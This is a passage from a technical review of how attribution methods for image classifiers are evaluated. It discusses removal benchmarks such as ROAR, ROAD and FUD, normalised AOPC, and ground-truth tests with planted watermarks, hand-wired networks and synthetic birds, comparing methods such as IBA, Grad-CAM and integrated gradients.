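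But an optimiser can still search for a mask that the existing network happens to respond to. This may be how some IBA masks fitted to the correct label turned wrong predictions into right ones. Puli and colleagues exclude explanations computed using the label from their definition and treat them as a related problem. RDE seems safer because it is optimised to preserve the network's own score and averages over random replacements for the missing features.

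Fitting the mask to the network's own prediction instead of the label doesn't stop the mask from leaking the answer through what it omits. Suppose a set of photographs all have a certain cat in the left half, and the network answers "cat" for 80% of them and "dog" for the rest, because those have a dog on the right. Anyone who sees only the cat should give "cat" a probability of 0.8. If IBA keeps the cat when the answer is "cat" and the dog when it is "dog", learning that it kept the cat raises the probability to 1. The highlighted cat is real evidence for the prediction, but the map doesn't show that the absence of a dog also mattered.

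To test whether the mask's pattern supplies the answer, one could fit a mask to "bird" on a photograph of a bird, then apply the same mask and noise to the activations from photographs of cars. If the network often predicted "bird", the mask would be responsible. To look for leaks by omission, one could convert IBA's maps into sets of kept regions and score them with STRIPE-X, using the network's own predictions as labels.

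## Can the removal benchmarks be trusted?

A removal benchmark alone can't show that one attribution method is more faithful than another. Its scores also depend on how the network reacts to damaged images, whether the shape of the removed area reveals the class, and how smooth the attribution map is. Researchers have found ways to reduce the first two problems. The third remains, so good scores for methods with smooth maps, such as IBA and Grad-CAM, may partly reflect that smoothness.

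### Lost evidence or a damaged image?

When blanking pixels lowers a network's output, the pixels may have contained evidence, or the network may be reacting badly to an out-of-distribution image. In *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how unusual such images are by running partly blanked images from insertion and deletion tests on ResNet-50 through a standard out-of-distribution detector. The detector ranked a blanked image as more unusual than an ordinary photograph about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also point out that painting pixels black can add evidence. In a classifier that distinguishes black cats from white cats, blackening part of a black cat may raise the score for "black cat".

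### Remove-and-Retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2019. Their test, Remove-and-Retrain (ROAR), makes blanked pixels familiar by training a new network on them:

1. Train a network on the original images and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scored pixels, say 30% of them, with a fixed value such as the average colour of the dataset.
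3. Train a new network on the altered training images, with their original labels.
4. Measure the new network's accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat with other percentages.

Lower accuracy after removal counts as a better score, because it suggests that the map found the pixels that matter. Researchers also remove pixels at random for comparison. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hooker and colleagues found many popular methods did no better than random removal. Cai and colleagues got the same result on three image datasets. With 90% of the pixels removed, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all did worse than random.

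That could mean the methods are poor, but there are reasons to doubt the test. *EvalAttAI* (2023) objects that the retrained network has different weights from the one the attribution explains. Suppose every image contains two copies of the same clue and the original network uses only the left one. A faithful map highlights the left copy. Once ROAR deletes that copy, the retrained network learns to use the right one and loses no accuracy, so the faithful map gets a very poor score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) notes that Hooker and colleagues recognised that redundancy could cause such problems but did not observe a case in practice.

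Cai and colleagues blame negative attributions instead. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attributions first, so pixels with strongly negative attributions stay until the end, and these pixels often show the object itself. A feature can get a negative attribution even when it raises the network's raw score for the right class, because the network converts raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose "kite" and "eagle" are the only classes and have equal raw scores, and a patch of wing then adds 1 to the raw score for "kite" and 2 to the raw score for "eagle". The probability of "kite" falls from 0.5 to 0.27, so the wing gets a negative attribution. But a new network could still learn to recognise kites partly from the wings that ROAR leaves in the images.

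Their solution is to keep the highest-scored pixels and discard the rest, so higher accuracy indicates a better attribution method. They also retrain only the last layer instead of training a new network, which leaves most of the original intact. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training epochs, this was about 100 times faster than full retraining. A second test removes pixels in order of absolute score, and the final result is the area between the two tests' accuracy curves. On the STL-10 photographs, integrated gradients scored 21.67, SmoothGrad 0.92 and the plain gradient −0.41. On ImageNet, integrated gradients scored 21.50 with ResNet-50 but only 3.31 with a Swin transformer, where its curves were almost the same as those for random removal.

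Cai and colleagues treat the first ranking as support for their test, because theory had led them to expect integrated gradients to do best. The test is therefore weak evidence on whether methods with a theoretical basis work better, since that was one of the assumptions used to judge the test. Integrated gradients may also have an advantage because the test fills removed pixels with the same baseline value the method uses.

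### How the removed area gives away the class

Retraining also makes answer leakage possible. ROAR's new network can infer the label from the position of the blanked pixels, just as L2X's predictor could infer it from the position of the selected ones. *Evaluating Feature Attribution* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) analyses this leakage with mutual information.

Let $Y$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels, and $x'$ the altered image. One can split the information that $x'$ and $M$ jointly carry about the class in two ways, depending on which comes first:

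$$I(Y; x') + I(Y; M \mid x') = I(Y; M) + I(Y; x' \mid M).$$

Rearranging gives

$$I(Y; x') = I(Y; x' \mid M) + I(Y; M) - I(Y; M \mid x').$$

The left-hand side largely determines how accurate the new network can be. A fair test would measure only $I(Y; x' \mid M)$, the information in the remaining pixels. The term $I(Y; M)$ adds the information about the class contained in the mask's shape. The last term could cancel this addition, but it is zero if one can recover the mask from the altered image, for example when every removed pixel has the same unusual colour.

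Rong and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies images by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map highlights the object, and ROAR blanks it. If the remaining background is uninformative and the two classes are equally likely, the three terms on the right-hand side are 0, 1 and 0 bits. The new network classifies every image correctly from the position of the blank area, so a perfect map gets the worst possible score.

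They then measured the effect on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, using four variants each of integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, with no pixel values. With masks from integrated gradients combined with SmoothGrad, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. A mask that follows an object's outline is like a drawing of the object, which makes this result less surprising. A second, small network could identify the replaced pixels with almost no errors, so the last term in the equation can't have cancelled much of the leak.

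### Remove and Debias

Their replacement test, Remove and Debias (ROAD), hides the mask by filling each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{u,v} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{\text{4 direct neighbours}} x \;+\; \frac{1}{12}\sum_{\text{4 diagonal neighbours}} x.$$

If some neighbours are missing too, the method solves the equations for all the removed pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot recognise the filled pixels as exact averages of their neighbours.

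Rong and colleagues evaluated the new filling method by checking whether different versions of the test ranked the eight attribution methods in the same order. The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no agreement.

| Rankings compared | Fixed value | Average of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.09 | 0.59 |
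| Most relevant first and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.05 | 0.95 |

When removed pixels were filled with a fixed value, the order of removal could reverse the result. Among the four variants of integrated gradients, the one with SmoothGrad ranked last when the most relevant pixels were removed first, but ranked first when the least relevant pixels were removed first. With the new filling, it ranked first in both cases. Retraining now made little difference to the rankings, so ROAD leaves it out and tests the original network, which cut the time to evaluate one method from about 100 minutes to 42 seconds.

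ROAD is clearly better than ROAR with a fixed value, because a test whose result depends on the order of removal can't support a ranking. But agreement between versions doesn't prove them right, since they may share a bias. The filling also restores some of the evidence that the test is supposed to remove. Adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so an isolated pixel is restored nearly unchanged, but the middle of a large removed region is not. A map that scatters its top scores should therefore lose less evidence than one that concentrates them. Cai and colleagues also object that many methods measure importance relative to a baseline value, so a test that fills pixels with something else makes a different comparison.

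### How a map without information can get a better score

The data processing inequality says that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. If $\tilde{A}$ is computed from $A$ alone, perhaps with some unrelated randomness, then for any variable $Z$

$$I(Z; \tilde{A}) \le I(Z; A).$$

Song and colleagues apply this to attribution maps. Let $A$ be the map for a given image and let $Z$ stand for the model and the attribution method that produced it. Blurring the map without consulting the model can't add information about the model. So if blurring improves a method's ROAR score, the better score is not evidence that the map contains more information about the model.

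They prove with two pixels that a map can lose all its information and still score better. The pixels $X_1$ and $X_2$ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is $X_1$. For half of the images, chosen at random, the model relies on the first pixel ($Z = 1$), and for the rest it relies on the second ($Z = 2$). The map is $(2, 1)$ in the first case and $(1, 2)$ in the second, so it reveals exactly which pixel the model used. ROAR then removes the pixel with the higher score:

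- If $Z = 1$, the new network receives $(0, X_2)$, which is useless for predicting the label.
- If $Z = 2$, it receives $(X_1, 0)$, which contains the label.

Since the new network has no access to $Z$, it can't always distinguish these cases. The altered images contain 0.34 bits of information about the label, and the best possible accuracy is 75%.

Suppose we replace every map $(A_1, A_2)$ with $(A_1 + A_2,\; A_1 + A_2 - 0.5)$. The two original scores always add up to 3, so every new map is $(3, 2.5)$ and contains no information about the model. ROAR now removes the first pixel from every image, the new network can only guess, and accuracy falls to 50%. ROAR therefore rates a map that is the same for every model above one that correctly identified the model's behaviour.

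The example relies on a convenient choice of transformation, because giving the second pixel the higher score would have left $X_1$ in every image and raised accuracy to 100%. The example shows that a ROAR score can improve for reasons unrelated to the model, but experiments are needed to tell whether ordinary post-processing has this effect.

### Blurring improves the scores

Song and colleagues first removed pixels without using any attribution map. On CUB-200, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species, they removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area, then retrained. The table shows the accuracy of the retrained networks.

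| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither kind of mask contains any information about a model, yet at 50% the rectangle does better by 43 percentage points. This is probably because a network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, while a rectangle can hide the whole bird.

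The main experiment tested whether blurring real maps has a similar effect. It covered CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with nine kinds of map and with 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels removed, for 81 comparisons. Two of the maps, random pixels and an edge detector, ignore the model. Song and colleagues processed each map with either a Gaussian blur or a filter that replaces each pixel's score with the highest score in the surrounding 3×3 block. The table shows how often this improved the benchmark score.

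| Benchmark | Gaussian blur | Highest nearby score |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

These counts show only the direction of the change, and some of the differences were small. The 81 comparisons aren't independent, since each map appears at three removal rates. But the pattern is too consistent to be due to chance, and ROAD's better filling did not eliminate it.

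Smoothness also predicted the scores of unprocessed maps. Song and colleagues measured it by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring values and is low for a smooth map. Depending on the dataset and the removal rate, a straight-line fit on total variation explained 82% to 95% of the variance in accuracy across methods. With so few methods, the fit can't separate the effect of smoothness from the effects of other differences between them.

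Part of the effect may also arise because some blurred maps are better explanations. Blurring can't add information about the model, but if a map consists of correct scores plus noise at every pixel, averaging neighbouring scores reduces the noise and improves the ranking. This can't account for the random rectangles, because a random mask contains no signal for averaging to recover. A ROAR or ROAD score therefore depends on both the quality of a map's ranking and the shape of the area it removes, and nobody can separate the two from the score alone.

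### What this means for IBA and Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM and IBA both enlarge a small grid to the size of the image, so their maps are smooth without post-processing. Their removal scores may therefore include an advantage that pixel-level methods get only after blurring. This would explain why blurring had no consistent effect on squared Grad-CAM maps, a result Song and colleagues attribute to the maps' low resolution. Their study did not include IBA, so the size of any advantage it has is unknown.

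Zhang and colleagues had seen the same effect in 2021, when InputIBA matched Grad-CAM in ROAR only after they smoothed InputIBA's maps. The same objection applies to the good ROAR results of Grad-CAM and IBA on blood cells. The degradation test in the original IBA paper is probably less affected, because it removes solid square tiles for every method, even those with noisy maps. With a smooth map, the removed tiles would still tend to be adjacent and leave larger holes.

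Other tests penalise coarse maps. Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) compared four Grad-CAM-type methods in *NObSP*, and all four scored near zero on a test that perturbs individual pixels. For their main comparison they used patches of 8 to 32 pixels, and the methods averaged between 0.582 and 0.614. Patches are a reasonable choice for coarse maps, and Caicedo and colleagues acknowledge that no single metric is neutral between families of methods. But their test fills the patches with zeros and doesn't retrain the network, so it can't separate the effect of losing evidence from the effect of damaging the image.

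Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation alongside the ROAR score. A stronger control would blur every method's maps to the same smoothness before comparing them and include random maps of that smoothness as a baseline. *ICE* (2026) applies a similar idea to text by comparing highlighted words with random words under the same intervention. For images, the random masks would need the same shape as the real ones, since scattered pixels are much too weak a baseline.

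### Refilling images with a diffusion model

The test that Zhu and colleagues propose, called FUD, deals with damaged images by repairing them. Zhu and Jin also led the work on the Narrowing Information Bottleneck. FUD keeps the pixels that a map ranks highest and generates the rest with a diffusion model:

1. Replace the lower-ranked pixels with random noise.
2. Use the diffusion model to move the image, step by step, towards something that resembles a real photograph, while holding the kept pixels fixed.
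3. After about 5% of the steps, also push the image away from the class that the map explains, so that the diffusion model doesn't paint in new evidence for it.
4. Record the original network's confidence in that class.

The better map is the one that preserves more confidence with the same share of pixels. In the third step, the direction of each update is

$$\nabla_x \log P(x) - \nabla_x \log P(y \mid x),$$

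where the diffusion model supplies the first term and the network under test supplies the second.

Zhu and colleagues tested FUD with eleven attribution methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. On ResNet-50, the out-of-distribution detector ranked FUD's images as more unusual than real ones 69% of the time, compared with about 90% for images from insertion and deletion. For a vision transformer, the figures were 65% and 88%. The network's confidence also fell more steadily as pixels were removed. The researchers measured this with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if confidence falls at every step and near 0 if it rises about as often as it falls. With FUD, $\tau$ was higher for all eleven methods on both networks. For integrated gradients on ResNet-50, it rose from 0.22 to 0.69.

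These results show that FUD's images are more realistic, though the detector can still tell many of them from real photographs. They don't show that FUD ranks attribution methods correctly. A steady fall in confidence is weak evidence of that, because the third step itself lowers confidence and has more pixels to work with as the test removes more, so even a random ranking might produce a smooth curve. The third step also uses the network's gradient, which can change the output through adjustments too small for a person to notice. Zhu and colleagues concede that this step could amplify such adversarial effects if they kept only the unimportant pixels, so FUD runs in only one direction.

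A good repair can also undo the removal, which is a more basic problem. When Zhu and colleagues removed half of the pixels according to integrated gradients, the refilled images had a structural similarity of 0.948 to the originals, where 1 means identical. Most of the removed content had come back, though they present the score as a sign of quality. When the removed pixels are scattered, the remaining ones give a diffusion model clues about the whole picture, so FUD might favour noisy maps, the opposite of ROAR's bias. Comparing random scattered pixels with random rectangles, as Song and colleagues did for ROAR, would test this.

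FUD is also slow because generating each image takes a few seconds. At three seconds per image, testing one method on one network with 1,000 photographs and nine removal levels would take 7.5 hours. The eleven methods included neither IBA nor Grad-CAM, so the main results don't show how either would rank on repaired images.

### Comparing scores between models

All of these corrections concern comparisons between attribution methods on one model. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, examine what happens when researchers compare removal scores between models. They study the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average fall in output as one removes the $N$ features in order of their scores:

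$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus T_k})\big].$$

Take two linear models with four inputs, all set to 1:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4.$$

Both models output 1, and in both cases the weights are the correct attributions. Removing the inputs of $f_1$ one at a time, from the largest weight down, lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1, for an average of 0.75. For $f_2$ the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, for an average of 0.9. The second model gets a better score from an equally correct attribution because it relies on fewer inputs.

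Interactions between inputs also affect the best possible score. No order of removal can score above 0.6 on a model that computes $0.7(x_1 \text{ OR } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ OR } x_4)$, because removing one input of a redundant pair doesn't change the output. With AND in place of OR, the best score is 0.925.

Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score by the lowest and highest values that any order of removal could achieve for that model and input:

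$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}.$$

The correct attributions for $f_1$ and $f_2$ both score 1 on this scale. For real models, the highest achievable raw score varies widely. On short restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, it averaged about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Normalising often changed which model appeared to have more faithful explanations, but it rarely changed the order of attribution methods within a model. On a news dataset, when the top-ranked words were removed first, the rank correlation between raw and normalised scores was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for attribution methods. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared raw scores between models, and argue that those studies' conclusions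 may need to be re-examined.

IBA's degradation scores on ResNet-50 and VGG-16 also can't show which network IBA explains better, because Schulz and colleagues rescaled the start and end of each curve but didn't adjust for the best area an attribution could achieve between them.

Finding the limits takes a lot of computation, because $N$ features can be ordered in $N!$ ways. Edin and colleagues use a beam search, which builds an order one feature at a time and keeps only the $B$ most promising candidates. This takes about $BN^2$ runs of the model. With $B = 5$, a 100-word text took around a minute on a high-end graphics card, but the news dataset required $B = 1{,}000$ for stable results. An image cut into 784 tiles would take about three million runs even with $B = 5$, so the method is hardly practical for images at that resolution.

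Damaged inputs are a problem for normalised scores too. The search looks for the removal order that changes the output most, and it may find one that disrupts the model instead of one that removes the evidence the model uses. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which directly optimising removal scores produced such orders. An accurate attribution could then score well below 1, because the upper limit reflects how easily masking disrupts the model.

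## Which methods succeed when the correct attribution is known?

No attribution method succeeds in every test with a known answer. Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM often rank near the top, but their ranks depend on the network, the baseline value and the scoring rule. Few of these studies include an information-theoretic method. IBA did well in one and scored about the same as integrated gradients in another, which is too little evidence to call it more faithful than the heuristics.

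To know the correct attribution in advance, researchers can alter a dataset so that only one feature predicts the label, set a network's weights by hand, or build images from removable parts.

### Altering the data

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine a cancer detector trained on X-rays from two hospitals, one of which stamps its images with a timestamp and also treats more cancer patients. An attribution method should reveal whether the detector relies on the timestamp. To test this, they forced networks to rely on a feature of their choice:

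1. Take photographs of two similar bird species and give each photograph a random label, positive or negative.
2. Alter part of every positive image by adding a watermark or pixel noise, blurring it, or changing its brightness or hue. Leave the negative images alone.
3. Train a ResNet-34 on the result.
4. Measure what share of the map's total absolute attribution falls inside the altered region.

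The species no longer predicts the label, so a network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of only 50%. A network that reaches 95% must be using the altered region, and nearly all of the attribution should fall there. This kind of watermark works much like a trojan, a hidden trigger that makes a network give a chosen answer.

The network may also classify an image as negative because the watermark is missing, in which case a correct attribution map highlights the empty corner. Zhou and colleagues therefore measure attribution in the same region for both classes.

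One study trained 100 networks, 70 of which passed 95% accuracy, and tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near the input. SHAP did best, placing on average 69% of its attribution in a region that covered 40% of the image. A random map would have placed 40% there. None of the five methods consistently came close to 100%. They were often better at detecting a watermark's presence than its absence, so a map may mislead people about why a network made a negative prediction.

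Zhou and colleagues also let the bird carry some information, by keeping each original label with probability $r$ instead of randomising it completely. Shapley values then set a minimum for the alteration's share. A near-perfect network has an accuracy of 1 with the alteration, ½ with neither source of information, and at most $r$ with the bird alone. Averaging over the two orders in which one can reveal the sources, the alteration contributes at least

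$$\tfrac12\big[(1 - \tfrac12) + (1 - r)\big] = \tfrac12(1.5 - r).$$

The total gain in accuracy is ½, so the alteration's share is at least $1.5 - r$, or 70% when $r = 0.8$. As expected, SHAP's attribution to watermarks fell as $r$ rose, but its attribution to the other alterations did not, even though SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values. The comparison is slightly inexact because the bound applies to the network's accuracy over a dataset, while SHAP explains single outputs.

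None of the image methods was information-theoretic. The methods most similar to L2X in the study were two rationale models for text, in which a selector picks words and a classifier receives only those words. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. With one exception, the rationale models selected the articles almost perfectly. Attention weights, which many people read as attributions, did much worse, with articles receiving 8.6% of the attention while making up 7.9% of the words.

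In a harder version, the articles in one half of each review matched the label and those in the other half were random. The rationale models still selected almost only articles, but they included some of the uninformative ones, and the model trained by reinforcement learning did so more often. A reader would conclude that these uninformative articles had influenced the prediction.

Randomising the labels matters because the network may not use a planted feature. An earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), compares pairs of models and inputs in which the relative importance of features is supposed to be known. It finds that some methods are more likely than others to credit unimportant features. Zhou and colleagues object that when the foreground and the background both predict the label, the network may use only one of them, and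 a faithful map would then score poorly.

### Wiring the network by hand

*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the same problem with images that had one informative object in the centre and another at the edge. A trained network reached 100% accuracy. Its accuracy stayed at 100% with the edge object alone but fell to 50%, or chance, with the central object alone. The network had learned to ignore the central object, although the planted answer included both.

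They therefore set the weights themselves. Their main network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters and reports which colour covers the most pixels. It recognises colours by combining ReLUs into a detector for a single whole number $N$:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x - i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - i - 1)\big), \qquad I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big).$$

For whole numbers, $I_{>i}(x)$ is 1 if $x$ exceeds $i$ and 0 otherwise. With $N = 5$, an input of 5 exceeds 4 but not 5, so the detector returns 1. For an input of 6, which exceeds both, it returns 0. Three such detectors, one each for red, green and blue, identify a colour, and the remaining layers count its pixels. Every pixel of the winning colour therefore counts equally in favour of the answer, and pixels of the other colours count against it.

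Zhang and colleagues scored each map by precision (the share of the attribution on relevant pixels) and recall (how much of the relevant area it covers), combined them into an F1 score, and counted 0.5 as a pass. Many results depended on a setting:

- Integrated gradients and occlusion passed when the baseline value was the images' true background colour, $(20, 20, 20)$. They failed with black, $(0, 0, 0)$, a common default that differs from it only slightly.
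- LIME treats each segment of the image as one feature. It passed or failed depending on which algorithm drew the segments.
- DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. It passed only when the test ignored signs.
- IBA, Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation passed when the test counted only evidence in favour of the answer.

Zhang and colleagues describe IBA as the most faithful of the last three methods. Its precision and recall were high and similar to Grad-CAM's, while extremal perturbation had low precision because its masks included irrelevant features. IBA's high recall is a little surprising, since a fraction of the winning colour's pixels would be enough to preserve the prediction once the mask had removed the other colours. The blur in IBA's mask may have raised recall by spreading scores to neighbouring pixels.

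This is the most direct evidence in IBA's favour, but it is limited. Zhang and colleagues blurred the correct attribution for these three methods because their maps are coarse, so the scores are not directly comparable with those of pixel-level methods. The network also adds up its evidence pixel by pixel, with none of the redundancy that makes IBA's maps hard to interpret. Three of the researchers, Zhang, Li and Khakzar, had helped develop InputIBA, so they weren't entirely neutral, though they had no obvious reason to favour IBA over Grad-CAM.

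Hand-wired networks can also test the removal benchmarks. In one version, any colour outside the planned set triggers extra channels that disrupt the count, which imitates how a trained network may react to an out-of-distribution input. In another version, unfamiliar colours have no effect. Zhang and colleagues ranked the attribution methods by F1 score and by each of three removal tests. The table shows the rank correlation between each test's ranking and the F1 ranking.

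| Removal test | Network disrupted by unfamiliar colours | Network unaffected |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.65 | 0.81 |

With the disruption, the insertion ranking was unrelated to the correct one. Unfamiliar inputs may disrupt real networks less, but insertion was the weakest test even without the disruption. The claims that InputIBA and CoIBA outperform other methods rely heavily on insertion scores.

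### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, trained the network on synthetic images of birds whose parts could be removed. They designed 4 beaks, 3 eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, and used 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations as species. They then rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images. Half of the training images could have parts missing, so a bird without a beak resembles images the network was trained on.

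They compared 24 combinations of a network and an explanation method, averaging three kinds of score. The first measures whether the map highlights all and only the relevant parts. The second measures whether the attributions rank the parts by how much the output falls when each is removed. The third measures whether the map changes appropriately with the class being explained. The table gives the average for several methods.

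| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gradient times input | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| LRP adapted to transformers | – | – | 0.86 |

On VGG16, the difference between Grad-CAM and integrated gradients is too small to rank them, because retraining the same network can change the average by up to 0.039. On the other two networks, Grad-CAM does much worse than integrated gradients.

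The original 24 combinations did not include IBA, but Hong and colleagues reported a score of 80.8 for it on FunnyBirds with a vision transformer, which corresponds to 0.81 in the table. Their score for the adapted LRP is almost the same as the one above, so the two sets of results are probably comparable. If so, IBA is roughly level with integrated gradients and well ahead of Grad-CAM. IBA's weak point was responding to a change of class, which integrated gradients did well, scoring 0.91. CoIBA's average is higher than that of every method in the table, but its developers ran that test, and an independent group has more reason to tune all the methods equally.

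BagNet, a network that classifies small patches of the image separately and combines the results, had the highest average in the original study, 0.90. One can nearly read the correct attribution off such a network, so its high score suggests that good attributions do well on the test. Scores for ranking the parts were low. Integrated gradients scored only 0.59 to 0.67, where a random map scores 0.5. This may be partly because ordinary networks combine information across the whole image. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that poor attribution methods may not be the only reason for the low scores, and that one number per part may be too simple to describe what the network does.

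### The same idea on photographs

Nobody can render a photograph without its beak, but one can train a network to expect missing patches. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, propose a test that works as follows:

1. Divide each ImageNet photograph into 16 patches.
2. Train an existing network for another 30 epochs, blanking one random patch in half of the images.
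3. Blank each patch of a test image in turn and record how far the raw score for the correct class falls.
4. Add up the attribution in each patch, and compute the rank correlation between these sums and the falls in the score.

The choice of patch doesn't depend on the image, its label or the attribution method, so the blank area can't reveal the class. All methods are also tested on the same network, unlike in Remove-and-Retrain. The correct attribution is measured rather than planted in the data, but it applies only to the kinds of input the network saw in training.

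The extra training might change what the network uses. Hesse and colleagues found that ResNet-50's accuracy rose only from 76.12% to 76.92%. The probability it gave the correct class moved by 0.049 on average, compared with an average difference of 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Its Grad-CAM maps also stayed close to the originals. These averages don't rule out large changes on particular images, but they make it unlikely that the training produced a substantially different network.

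None of the 23 attribution methods tested was information-theoretic. On an ordinary ResNet-50, integrated gradients with a baseline of random pixel values scored highest, at 0.255, followed by Grad-CAM at 0.236, so even the best method gives only a weak indication of which patches matter most. A high score is possible, since BagNet scored 0.797.

A correct map can also score low when two patches contain the same clue, because a test that blanks one patch at a time penalises the map for crediting both. Hesse and colleagues accept that they measure a simplified version of the network, in which each patch acts independently, but argue that every explanation has to simplify in some way.

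### How the ranking changes with the test

Hesse and colleagues also ran most of the methods through three other tests: the same patch test without the extra training, one that removes patches progressively, and one that removes single parts in FunnyBirds. The table converts the FunnyBirds scores to correlations, so 0 means chance in that column too.

| Method | One patch, with extra training | One patch, without it | Progressive removal | FunnyBirds, one part |
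|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, random baseline | 0.255 | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.12 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 | 0.208 | 0.162 | 0.17 |
| The same, absolute values | 0.111 | 0.174 | 0.264 | 0.05 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 | 0.537 | 0.11 |
| RISE | 0.131 | 0.192 | 0.480 | 0.15 |
| Plain gradient, absolute values | 0.127 | 0.183 | 0.196 | 0.03 |

Grad-CAM scores far better than integrated gradients in progressive removal tests, but the best version of integrated gradients overtakes it once the network has been trained on images with missing patches. This would be expected if Grad-CAM's lead came partly from the network's response to damaged images, or from the smoothness of Grad-CAM's maps, since smooth maps score better in removal tests.

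Taking absolute values helps integrated gradients in progressive removal but hurts it in the other three tests. Hesse and colleagues suspect that the sign of a score matters more when the image stays close to the original, and its size matters more when most of the image is gone. A further test supports this. When they recomputed the attributions after every removal, so that each image stayed close to the one used to compute them, the signed versions did best.

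The better baseline for integrated gradients also varies with the images. A zero baseline did better on the artificial birds and a random one did better on photographs, even though the patch test blanks patches with zeros. Using the test's baseline value therefore doesn't always help a method.

The scores also depend on the network. Most methods scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50 and lower on the vision transformer. Scores were also lower on deeper or wider ResNets. The ranking of the methods was fairly stable across the three architectures, unlike in FunnyBirds. Removing the normalisation layers and bias terms improved nearly all of the scores. By this measure, more accurate networks were generally harder to explain.

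Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) found in *The Directed Prediction Change* that a ranking can mislead even when the network is trivial. They produced 4,744 explanations with seven attribution methods, not including IBA, using photographs of skin lesions and records of home loans. For each dataset they trained a neural network and a linear model. The gradient of a linear model is exactly its weights, which anyone can read, yet it did only about as well as random scores on a common removal test.

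For example, $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + x_2$ outputs $-1$ at the input $(-1, 1)$. The gradient is $(2, 1)$, so the test first replaces $x_1$ with a baseline of 0. The output rises to 1, which counts as an error because the output should fall. Integrated gradients gives $(-2, 1)$, so the test replaces $x_2$ first and the output falls to $-2$, as it should. Both attributions are correct, because the gradient describes the effect of increasing each input, while integrated gradients describes the effect of each input having its value instead of zero.

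Iselborn and colleagues therefore adjust the test to account for the direction in which each feature moves and the sign of its attribution. The adjusted test is fairer to gradient-type methods, though the improvement was smaller on images than on the loan data. Their finding also casts doubt on any ranking that mixes the two kinds of method. A medical user who wants to know how a slightly darker lesion would change the diagnosis needs a different method from a user who wants to know what the lesion contributed to it.

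### Do toy models resemble real ones?

Li and colleagues object that a method can do well on planted features by matching their size and shape. They built two datasets from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. In one, a square watermark showed the number of the class. In the other, horizontal stripes encoded that number in binary. They designed one dummy method that favoured squares and another that favoured stripes. Each did very well on the matching dataset and poorly on the other.

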